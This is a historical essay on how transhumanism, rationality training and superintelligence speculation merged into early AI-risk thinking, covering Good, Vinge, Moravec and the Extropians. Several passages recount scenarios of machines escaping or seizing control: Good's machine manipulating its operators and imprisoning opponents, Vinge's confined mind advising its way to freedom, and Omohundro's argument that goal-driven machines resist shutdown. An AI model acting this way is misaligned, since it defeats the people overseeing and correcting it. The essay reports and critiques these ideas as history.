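# How rationality training, transhumanism and concern about superintelligence merged into early AI-risk thinking

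## The three strands and how a merger of ideas can be traced

Early AI-risk thinking took shape between roughly 1990 and 2012. Its adherents believed that people may one day build machines far smarter than themselves, that such machines could wreck humanity's future, and that somebody should work on the problem before the machines exist. They drew on three older bodies of thought: speculation about machines smarter than humans; transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of body and mind; and the psychology of reasoning errors, and attempts to train people out of them. By about 2012, one small community with its own blogs, charities and donors had taken up all three.

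The three strands were only partly separate. The Extropians, a libertarian and very optimistic group of transhumanists, already valued rational thinking. Their leader, Max More (1996), described members in *The Extropian Principles* as committed to "honing their rationality". He also mentioned a coming Singularity in the document and recommended a book on robots that outgrow their makers. These ideas appeared together years before anyone combined them into a worry about AI.

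### Three questions

The people who asked what would happen when machines surpassed us first wanted a forecast. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote of the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human minds make the future impossible to predict. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific originality, wisdom and dealing with other people. The definition excludes chess programs, which are good at only one thing. Bostrom argued that it also excludes companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at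 many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. He left open what a superintelligence would be made of and whether it would be conscious, and his definition doesn't specify whether it would benefit anyone. He spent much of the paper estimating when a supercomputer would match the brain's computing power. He put that power between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, extrapolated the growth of computer speed, and arrived at dates between 2004 and 2024.

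Transhumanists wanted to use technology to improve human life, preferably within their own lifetimes. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the name in a 1957 essay, and Max More gave it its modern use around 1990. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* gives two definitions. His own early one is about carrying the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. The other comes from the *Transhumanist FAQ*, a collectively written introduction from 2003, which affirms "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason". This combines two claims, that fundamental change is possible and that it would be good, and a person can accept either one alone. The FAQ also uses the word for the study of the promises and dangers of such technologies, which left room for people who came to worry about them. Transhumanists saw machines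 mostly as a means of improving people. More expected people to evolve together with their technology and eventually merge with it, so in his view a superintelligence might be a later stage of oneself.

Psychologists were asking how people can reason with fewer errors long before bloggers were. They compared people's judgements with those that logic and probability theory prescribe, and found a gap. Keith Stanovich and Richard West noted in *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000) that researchers had by then argued for almost two decades over what the gap means.

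Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to create a benevolent AI, wrote about what counts as reasoning well on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Yudkowsky (2009) used "epistemic rationality" for systematically making one's beliefs more accurate and "instrumental rationality" for systematically achieving one's values. A smoker who knows the health statistics and wants above all to live long, but lights another cigarette, lacks instrumental rationality despite having accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky did not invent this distinction, which Stanovich also drew in Progress-Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009) and credited to cognitive scientists in general.

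Probability theory is the formal standard for rational beliefs, and decision theory for rational actions. Probability theory shows, for example, that it is a mistake to think Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz, because every jazz-playing accountant plays jazz. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can do the full calculations for most real problems, so he thought people also had to learn the craft of noticing and correcting their own flaws. Rationality training tries to teach that craft. People disagreed about its purpose. One commenter on LessWrong's 2013 rerun of the essay held that accurate beliefs are valuable only because they help you act. On that view, coming to believe something alarming about AI has no value until it changes what a person does.

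### Expected value

Later arguments about AI risk rely heavily on a calculation from decision theory. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. On a scale of the walker's preferences, staying dry while carrying an umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and staying dry with free hands scores 10. The value of each choice is the sum of its possible scores, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

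Philosophers call the result expected utility when the scores measure preference. Expected value is the same sum, but the scores can measure any good, such as money or lives saved.

The rule gives more surprising results when a small probability is combined with a large stake. Suppose the chance of rain is only 1 in 100, but the walker's bag holds the only copy of a manuscript, so a soaking now scores −1,000. Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −0.1, while taking it still comes to 5, so the walker should carry it even though it almost certainly won't rain. Many arguments for working on unlikely catastrophes have the same structure. They also have the same weakness, because somebody has to supply the numbers. If a soaking scores −400 instead, leaving the umbrella comes to 5.9, and the walker should leave it behind.

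Maximising expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories (2022), but it faces four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Anyone who applies the rule to the whole human future faces at least two of these, because the stakes have no obvious upper limit and there is no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate a probability.

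### Chronology

Most of these dates come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | I. J. Good writes "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" |
| 1974 | Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman publish "Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases" |
| 1988 | Max More and Tom Morrow bring out the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge publishes "The Coming Technological Singularity" |
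| 1998 | Nick Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
| 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes version 1.0 of "Creating Friendly AI", on designing a benevolent superintelligence |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford |
| 2006 | The economist Robin Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias |
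| 2009 | Yudkowsky founds LessWrong |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* |

### Four kinds of evidence

A list of dates can't show that ideas merged, because they may only have coexisted. Sociologists face the same problem when they study whether one protest movement changed another. Meyer and Whittier (1994), in *Social Movement Spillover*, studied how the American women's movement influenced the peace movement and proposed four routes: coalitions between organisations, overlapping communities, shared personnel, and changes in the wider environment. Ring-Ramirez and Earl (2021), in *Spillover Through Shared Agendas*, added the case in which one movement makes a serious and lasting commitment to another's goals, rather than sharing a cause at a single protest. The scheme applies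 only loosely here, because people who wrote to mailing lists are not much like people who marched, but it suggests looking for shared members, shared meeting places, borrowed arguments and shared money.

Shared members are the easiest link to find. The acknowledgements of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, as reposted by the futurist Lifeboat Foundation, thank Yudkowsky for editorial help with version 2.0 and credit Bostrom with substantial additions on future scenarios. So two people central to later AI-risk thinking worked on transhumanism's standard introduction. This proves contact with the movement, but not that either of them took a particular idea from it, since people can belong to many groups and keep their interests separate.

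Historians can learn more from meeting places that left a written record. The Extropians' mailing list and, later, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong preserved what people wrote to each other, so a reader can see who answered whom and sometimes who conceded a point.

The clearest case of a merger of ideas is a borrowed argument, in which one strand uses a premise from another, as when a finding about biased judgement becomes a reason to distrust optimistic forecasts about AI. Similarity alone is poor evidence of influence, because people can reach the same idea independently. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published warnings about automation in 1960 that a later reader found similar to Yudkowsky's, according to Timelines Wiki. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of advanced AI in 2004, and according to MIRI's blog, he had apparently recognised them independently of Bostrom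 and Yudkowsky. A citation, a direct reply or a distinctive term that passes from one text to the next is much better evidence of influence.

Funding is better evidence of how the community held together than of where its ideas came from. Timelines Wiki names the investor Peter Thiel and the programmer Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the field between 2000 and 2012. But a donor can back two causes for unrelated reasons, and large gifts tend to arrive after an organisation exists to receive them.

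All four kinds of evidence share a flaw that Ring-Ramirez and Earl found throughout their own field. Researchers nearly always pick pairs of movements that they already expect to be connected, and then find the connection. Anyone who knows that machine intelligence, transhumanism and rationality ended up together will tend to see them together in old documents. Checking what else each document contained helps. More's 1996 reading list includes Hans Moravec's book about robots, *Mind Children*, but also Ayn Rand, free-market economics, nanotechnology, smart drugs, cryonics and *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*. A reader in 1996 would have had little reason to expect AI risk to outlast the other topics.

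The statement is just as useful for what it lacks. Its author recommended "applied cognitive psychology" and the study of decision theory, yet the reading list has no book on systematic errors of judgement. Reason appears mainly as an attitude to adopt in opposition to faith and dogma, with little about the specific errors that even sceptics make. The statement also expresses no fear of machines. Innovation "excites rather than frightens us", More wrote, and he harshly criticised environmentalists who predicted doom. All three strands are present in the text, but the conclusion that later joined them is missing, so finding the strands together is not enough to show that they had merged.

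### Memory and the archive

Much of what people know about this history comes from participants, who often gave their accounts a decade or more later. Research on business executives suggests how unreliable such accounts can be. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. Of the later accounts, 58 percent disagreed with the earlier ones. The errors seemed systematic, and Golden suggested that executives had either forgotten or wanted to make their past conduct look good. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined the study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and were less pessimistic. They argued that researchers can use recollections if the questions that elicit them are reliable enough.

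That reply is fair, but it only partly resolves the problem here. Golden's executives had two years to forget, and founders of a movement that later became important have more reason than most to remember having been right early. But interviews can also correct the written record as well as confirm it, as a historian points out in Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine. A mailing list contains only what people chose to post, so it misses what they said in private. It makes sense to use recollections for motives and private conversations, and to check any dated claim against a document from the time.

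The Extropian Principles show how such a check works. Suppose a former member recalls that "Rational Thinking" was one of the group's founding principles. It is the seventh heading in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998), but the 1996 version has five principles, and rational thinking is not among them. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) told the mailing list on 4 September 1998 that the number had just grown from five to seven. The member would therefore be wrong about the heading for the earlier years but roughly right about the substance, because a version dated August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has also reposted, already calls for self-improvement through "reason and critical thinking".

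Comparing versions also reveals changes that few people would think to recall. In 1996 More wrote that accelerating progress was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a Singularity. The matching passage in the 1998 text still mentions the acceleration but not the Singularity. He had said that he wanted the new version to feel more sober, which may fully explain the change. Still, the change fits badly with any account in which the Extropians moved steadily towards the concerns of the later AI-risk community.

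Some of the text in a dated document may have been written later than the date suggests. The online copy of Bostrom's superintelligence paper carries a 1997 copyright line, a 1998 revision and postscripts from 2000, 2005 and 2008, so a quotation from it may date from a decade after the original. Yudkowsky posted his definition of rationality on 16 March 2009, but the text now online refers to "this volume", which suggests that somebody revised it for a book. The public archive of the Extropians' list also starts late. When More posted the principles in July 1996, he mentioned that the list had just moved to a new server and that messages were now appearing in the archive. For earlier years, historians depend much more on printed magazines, private copies and memory.

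## The argument that machines could surpass people, before there was a movement

The first arguments that machines might surpass people appeared in newspapers, lectures and technical reports, so readers can follow them without relying on anyone's memory. These sources also show how long people held the idea before organising around it.

In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's new theory to levers, watches and steam engines. He argued that usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals, and that machines were improving far faster. Eventually, he wrote, "we shall find ourselves the inferior race". He expected the machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them well because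 they would need people to feed them, mend them and build their young. He then called for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, because the letter also imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines".

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up the forecast in 1951. He thought that once machines could think at all, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing named the novel himself, so his debt to Butler is documented. In another talk that year, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Even then, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

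Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He warned instead, in *Science* in 1960, that people who start a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Such a machine can do harm just by acting quickly on a badly chosen instruction, even if it is neither hostile nor cleverer than its makers.

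Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, posting on LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), collected many of these early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. His timeline has thirteen dated entries between 1863 and 1993. Four begin with a play, story or novel, and the timeline leaves out Wiener. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had grown gradually as they "passed from mind to mind", which seems right. But his labels make some of the old texts look more modern than they are. For example, he credits a 1977 novel about a computer worm with the "treacherous turn", a term from a book that Bostrom had not yet published.

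### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was the most persistent of these writers. Three of Muehlhauser's thirteen entries are his, and in his notes Good traced the idea back to a book review he published in 1951. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined spending $100 million on a machine that could design a better one. At that point, he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought it could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

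Readers usually quote the later version. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest of the argument takes him two sentences, and an article in Gizmodo called it "a simple and elegant proof". It looks less like a proof once the steps are written out:

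1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at it.
3. Such a machine can therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Its successors can do the same, and the returns do not fade as the machines improve.
5. Therefore machine intelligence will grow explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

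Premise 2 separates Good's argument from Butler's. Butler thought machines would need us because he assumed humans would continue to build them, whereas in Good's argument machines do that work themselves.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which Good never stated. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 115 and 117.5, and none ever reaches 120. If the gains stay at 10, the scores rise without limit, but steadily. To get an explosion, the gains have to grow or each generation has to take less time than the last. Every machine can design a better one in all of these cases, so we can't tell from that fact alone which case we are in. Step 3 has a smaller gap of the same kind, because a machine could be far better than people at design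 and still fail to improve on itself.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered the possibility that a brain above a certain size would run into "insuperable problems of organisation", as firms and countries can. He offered more ordinary reasons why people aren't cleverer, such as the danger of a bigger head making them top-heavy, and thought it "odds on" that machines faced no such ceiling. In a dissenting note below the essay, an associate editor of the book wrote that some problems might be so hard that even a very good machine would make slow progress on them, and gave psychical research as the example.

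Good also supported the explosion with an argument about cost. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since people could already make human brains by having children. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. In 1962 he had made the same point with a series that ran from a small lizard to a baby and then, for slightly more money, to "the baby Newton and better". If he was right, going from ordinary to superhuman ability is a small step compared with reaching ordinary ability in the first place. That makes premise 1 more plausible, but it gives little indication of how far machines would improve afterwards. Yudkowsky later restated the question in terms of the returns on reinvesting intelligence in itself, and the economist Robin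 Hanson doubted on economic grounds that one machine could pull so far ahead.

### The docile machine

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, as long as it is "docile enough" to explain how they can control it. This condition is nearly circular, because people would need the machine's cooperation to learn how to make it cooperate. They would also struggle to check its advice, since by definition it outthinks them at everything, including deception. And a docile first machine might still design successors that aren't docile.

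He returned to the subject for more than twenty years without filling this gap. In 1959 he said it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he wanted them "properly 'motivated'", and answered the objection that machines have no motives by pointing to homing missiles, which behave as if they had. By 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he had seen why switching off the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and favour older men who didn't fear for their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or even imprisoned. He concluded that people had to watch the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians. In 1982 he suggested that one might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that stand in the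 way of an ethical one. This is circular, because people would have to trust the first machine before they knew how to make one ethical.

None of this made Good want to slow down. His 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good proposed, half seriously, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine could be a loss to the world rather than a gain.

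The roboticist Hans Moravec also saw a danger in intelligent machines and recommended building them quickly. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that they "threaten our existence" and that people had very little choice but to build them. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy any culture that stopped advancing, and that a bigger and more competent culture would have a better chance of coping. But the sun will take billions of years to expand that far, and large asteroids rarely strike. His argument is therefore a much stronger case for building such machines eventually than for building them soon.

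Others thought that rivalry between nations would decide whether machines took control, whatever anyone recommended. A writer named Cade argued in 1966 that the first nation led by a superhuman machine would come to dominate the world, so other nations would have to hand over control to machines of their own or submit.

### Vinge and the Singularity

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He popularized the word ten years later with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it, he quoted Good at length and complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of his own argument. Vinge wrote that the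 kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
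- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge had to assume less than Good did, because only one of his routes has to work. But the first three, as he said, rely largely on better hardware, so a stall in computing would delay all three. He also offered something close to the premise missing from Good's argument. Humans can test ideas in their heads instead of waiting for natural selection, and minds that ran those tests faster would create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". This analogy with evolution leaves open whether each step gets harder.

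The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use such machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge doubted both. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner. Over a few subjective years, Vinge thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly superhuman", and thought that a strongly superhuman one would differ from us more profoundly, since a thousand years of running a dog's mind at high speed might never produce a human insight. The argument against confinement assumes that the masters act on advice they can't evaluate. Ignoring all the advice would make confinement more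 reliable, but the masters would then get no benefit from the machine.

He objected to rules because he expected any that were strict enough to be safe to make the machine less capable, and rivals would then prefer versions without them. He also expected competition to defeat laws against the technology, which would merely ensure that "someone else will get them first". He asserted this more than he argued for it, and did not consider treaties or regulators who might keep their rivals in check.

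Vinge preferred to pursue what he called intelligence amplification, which covers the second and third routes. He thought it "a much easier road" than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He suggested entering human-computer teams in chess tournaments, designing portable interfaces, and connecting electronics to nerves. He did not want anyone to cut funding for AI. He had hoped that amplification would also prove clearly safer, but he admitted that it had not. One early reader pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Vinge noted that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder. The essay reached the Extropians, who debated his ideas in 1998, and Yudkowsky also drew on those ideas.

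### Sceptics and dates

In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would "be surprised" if greater-than-human intelligence was created "before 2005 or after 2030". As of December 2026, four years of that window remain. His abstract gave a looser forecast of "within thirty years". That period ended in 2023, before anyone had built a machine that surpasses people at everything.

Vinge gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. Good's predictions are an example. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built before the century ended.

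Other sceptics doubted that machines could think at all. Vinge cited the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not the same as understanding anything, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human thought involves more than computation. If Penrose was right, machines might never match people at design, in which case premise 1 of Good's argument fails. But Searle's argument doesn't rule out a machine that designs excellent successors without understanding anything.

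Researchers also disagreed about how far computer hardware was from matching the brain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which might leave the machines of the day short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge said, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come. He gave a whole talk on that possibility in 2007.

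The astronomer Martin Rees was harsher, even though in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* he took seriously the chance that civilisation would not survive to 2100. He placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", as Burden and colleagues (2023) recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. He also compared belief in the Singularity with belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry the faithful up to heaven. Burden and colleagues call this scepticism "perfectly reasonable", because the ideas had no formal framework or observations to support them.

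Defenders can reply that none of the five steps contains a date. The lack of an ultraintelligent machine by 1978 made Good's forecast wrong, but it did not affect his reasoning about what such a machine would do. Good made a similar point in 1970 when he said that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the repercussions "would be so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to think about them. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it also protects the argument from most of the evidence that could count against it. A long run of missed dates should lower confidence in premise 1 at least a little. Dates also matter in practice, because anyone deciding whether to work on the problem now needs some idea of how long there is.

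### No association, no goals and no programme

In 1970, Good hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" of machines surpassing them, and he proposed that they start an association for the purpose. Over the following decades, his readers cited one another but did not form a movement. Some borrowed from him closely. In 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz repeated the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper almost word for word. The Singularity Institute opened thirty years after Good's proposal. Its researchers later began a paper with his argument, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

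These writers also didn't work out what a machine would want. Butler described his machines as serene and free of ambition but didn't say why. Vinge reasoned from the ways people treat animals. In his story about the off switch, Good assumed that the machine would rather stay on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a general explanation only in the 2000s, arguing that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running because it can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists. Saying that machines should serve people wasn't enough either. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots under orders to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist. Good's formula, twelve years later, was no more precise than those orders.

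The 1965 paper shows how little research there was on control. Good wrote only a few paragraphs about the explosion, and most of the rest is about how brains and machines might store and recall meanings. He came closest to a safety policy in 1959, when he worried that the transition from having no very good machines to having a great many would be very short. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and "give human beings a chance to adapt". Vinge's list of projects was about amplifying human intelligence and included nothing on making machines docile. According to Burden and colleagues, more rigorous work began in the 2000s, when researchers started to treat advanced AI as an agent that maximises expected value and to ask what such an agent would do.

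## Organised transhumanism and its mailing lists

Good never got the association he had proposed. The Extropians created the nearest thing to it, although they had organised because they wanted to live indefinitely, improve their own minds and leave the planet. They started a magazine, an institute, a series of conferences and an e-mail list, and several of the people who later worried about AI first argued about it there.

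### What the Extropians built

Max More, who grew up in Bristol, and Tom Morrow were graduate students with no money when they started. Both had chosen names to suit their outlook, and other members did the same. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More (2003) explained in *Principles of Extropy* that he meant the word only as a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish, evidently because some readers had taken it too literally.

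Their magazine covered a wide range of subjects. In the issue that contained Robin Hanson's *Idea Futures*, More offered readers material on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), artificial intelligence, smart drugs, space habitation and "speculative eschatology". Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) includes, in its 47 pages, Hans Moravec on "Pigs in cyberspace", J. Storrs Hall on nanocomputers, and the programmer Hal Finney on how electronic cash could protect privacy. People who subscribed to read about cryptography therefore also received articles about robots.

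*The Subculture*, a history of the group, dates the Extropy Institute to 1990 and names the futurist FM-2030 as its third founder. Bostrom later dated it to 1992 in his history of transhumanism. The institute held its first Extro conference in 1994. At the fifth, according to the institute's *Support our future*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote, "The Singularity Is Near", and the programmer Nick Szabo spoke on smart contracts.

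The Observer (1995) described Extropians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California, as "a science faction" of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians. They had a special handshake, in which two people locked fingers and shot their hands upwards until their arms were straight. Max More told a reporter that private ownership of resources might help the environment, and Ottawa Citizen (1995) called privatising the air "a typically Extropian solution". The group was small at the time, growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*.

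### The seven principles

More considered his principles the first comprehensive statement of transhumanism. In the 1998 version, More listed seven:

- "Perpetual Progress": people should seek more intelligence and an indefinite lifespan, and expand into the universe without end.
- "Self-Transformation": they should keep improving their bodies, minds and characters, by critical thinking now and by altering their brains when they can.
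- "Practical Optimism": they should expect good results and work for them. More contrasted this with faith, which waits for God, the state or extraterrestrials to solve the problem.
- "Intelligent Technology": they should use technology to overcome biological limits, as a means to a better life and never for its own sake.
- "Open Society": they should defend free speech, experiment and the rule of law, and distrust anyone with a plan for a perfect society.
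- "Self-Direction": each person should decide what to become, and accept the consequences.
- "Rational Thinking": they should accept no final intellectual authority and welcome criticism of what they already believe.

More revised the document much as the last principle recommends, by asking subscribers to criticise the 1998 draft. By late October, he told them, he had replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". The change softened the document's politics. In the 1996 version he wrote that people were evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of distributed power coordinated by the market. The 1998 version drops the hope of outgrowing democracy and allows for many kinds of institutions, as long as people are free to leave them.

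Rational thinking also became a principle of its own. More now wrote that science could help the mind overcome its "cognitive and sensory biases", and he warned of the human tendency to settle for any comfortable explanation and then defend it. The new reading list included Carl Sagan, Martin Gardner and Michael Shermer, who all wrote about why people believe nonsense. Their targets were mostly astrologers, cranks and faith healers, so a reader could come away feeling less prone to error. The list still had nothing by the psychologists who had measured errors in educated people's reasoning.

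In both versions, More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and promised in the same sentence not to stifle evolutionary advancement. He did not explain what to do if the two aims conflicted.

### Reason without foundations

More took his theory of reason, pancritical rationalism, from philosophy and presented it at the 1994 conference. It answers an old puzzle. If a rational person has to justify every belief, each reason needs another reason behind it, so the chain never ends, runs in a circle, or stops at something the person simply accepts. If it stops, a religious believer can reply that rationalists start from faith too. Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows through criticism, had conceded that nobody could justify rationalism itself by argument.

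Popper's student William Bartley thought this concession unnecessary. In *The Retreat to Commitment* he gave up justification altogether. He held that a rational person may hold any belief that has survived criticism so far, but must keep every belief open to more criticism, including the belief in this method. A subscriber to the Extropians' list explained the procedure in an exchange that continues in *Comments on the FAQ*, a 1999 message to the list. You start with a very simple conjecture, such as the principle that a statement and its denial can't both be true, test it by whatever criticism you have, and then use it to test more complicated conjectures.

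*Dynamic Faith in Pancritical Rationalism* (Cannon, 2011) reproduces an exchange between Max More and Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist. Cannon had argued that science itself depends on trust in non-contradiction, causality and the uniformity of nature. More replied that pancritical rationalism shows why "NOTHING need be taken on faith".

Subscribers had raised similar objections years earlier. When More (1997) recommended Bartley to Gregor Houston, Houston replied that people can only criticise rationality by using rationality, and asked, "Is this not circular?" This charge seems weaker than it looks. Testing a method by its own standards is circular if you count a pass as proof, but Bartley claimed no proof, and a method can fail its own test. *Comments on the FAQ* raises an objection that is harder to answer, that being open to criticism has itself become the foundation, so Bartley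 had only moved the problem. It is hard to see how anyone could criticise the principle of non-contradiction, for example, without relying on it. *Pancritical rationalism*, a critical essay on Bartley, adds that he wanted people to abandon a position when its supporting argument turned out to be invalid, which is odd advice from someone who held that positions need no support.

For people who argued about the future, the theory had a more practical gap. If two forecasts have both survived criticism so far, it doesn't say which to believe, or how strongly. A later writer on LessWrong ran into much the same problem. *Pancritical Rationalism Can Apply to Preferences and Behavior* called the theory a fundamental Extropian value that LessWrong had barely mentioned, and tried to extend it. The writer then withdrew the argument, having decided that the question came down to beliefs, which Bayes'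 rule already covers. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, supplies the degrees of belief that Bartley's theory lacks.

### Idea futures

Robin Hanson, then a programmer and later an economist, wanted to get degrees of belief from a market. *Idea futures* (Hanson, 1992) proposes betting markets on most controversial questions, with the current odds serving as the best available expert opinion. Hanson's aim was a visible expert consensus that rewarded honest contributions. He thought pundits did well by telling good stories and supporting each other, whether or not they turned out to be right.

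Ben and Ann could bet on the claim that scientists will revive a frozen dog by 2040. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $1. One pays $1 if the claim proves true, and the other pays $1 if it proves false. The bank takes no risk because exactly one coupon will pay. Ben thinks the chance is 10 percent and Ann thinks it is 30 percent, so Ben buys a pair and sells the "true" coupon to Ann for 20 cents.

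| | Ann, who paid 20 cents | Ben, who is 80 cents out of pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Claim proves true | gains 80 cents | loses 80 cents |
| Claim proves false | loses 20 cents | gains 20 cents |
| Expected gain by the person's own estimate | 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 20 = 10 cents | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10 cents |

Both expect to profit, so both are willing to trade, and the price of 20 cents gives everyone else an estimate of 20 percent. If Carol knows of an experiment that makes revival much more likely, she can make money by buying, which pushes the price up. Someone who buys only to sound exciting can expect to lose money.

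The scheme needs an honest judge and a claim precise enough to settle. It also works badly for distant dates unless the stakes earn interest, since few people will tie up 80 cents for decades to gain 20. It works worst for human extinction, because nobody can collect on a coupon that pays only if everyone is dead. Such a coupon would sell for almost nothing even if every trader thought extinction likely. The Extropians could learn something about cryonics from this kind of market, but very little about extinction, the danger some of them later feared most.

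Hanson had little success at first. He failed to sell a board game based on the idea, and he spent so long on the inner workings of a play-money version for e-mail that he neglected to make it easy to use. In 1994 David McFadzean showed the 1992 article to friends, and they put a play-money market on the web. Two years later McFadzean was also running the Extropians' mailing list.

### The World Transhumanist Association

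Nick Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Bostrom later wrote that they wanted an organisation for transhumanists of any politics, and a form of transhumanism that academics could respect, without the cultishness that some critics saw in earlier groups. The association's founding declaration called for research into the long-term consequences of new technologies, supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones, and declined to back any party or political platform.

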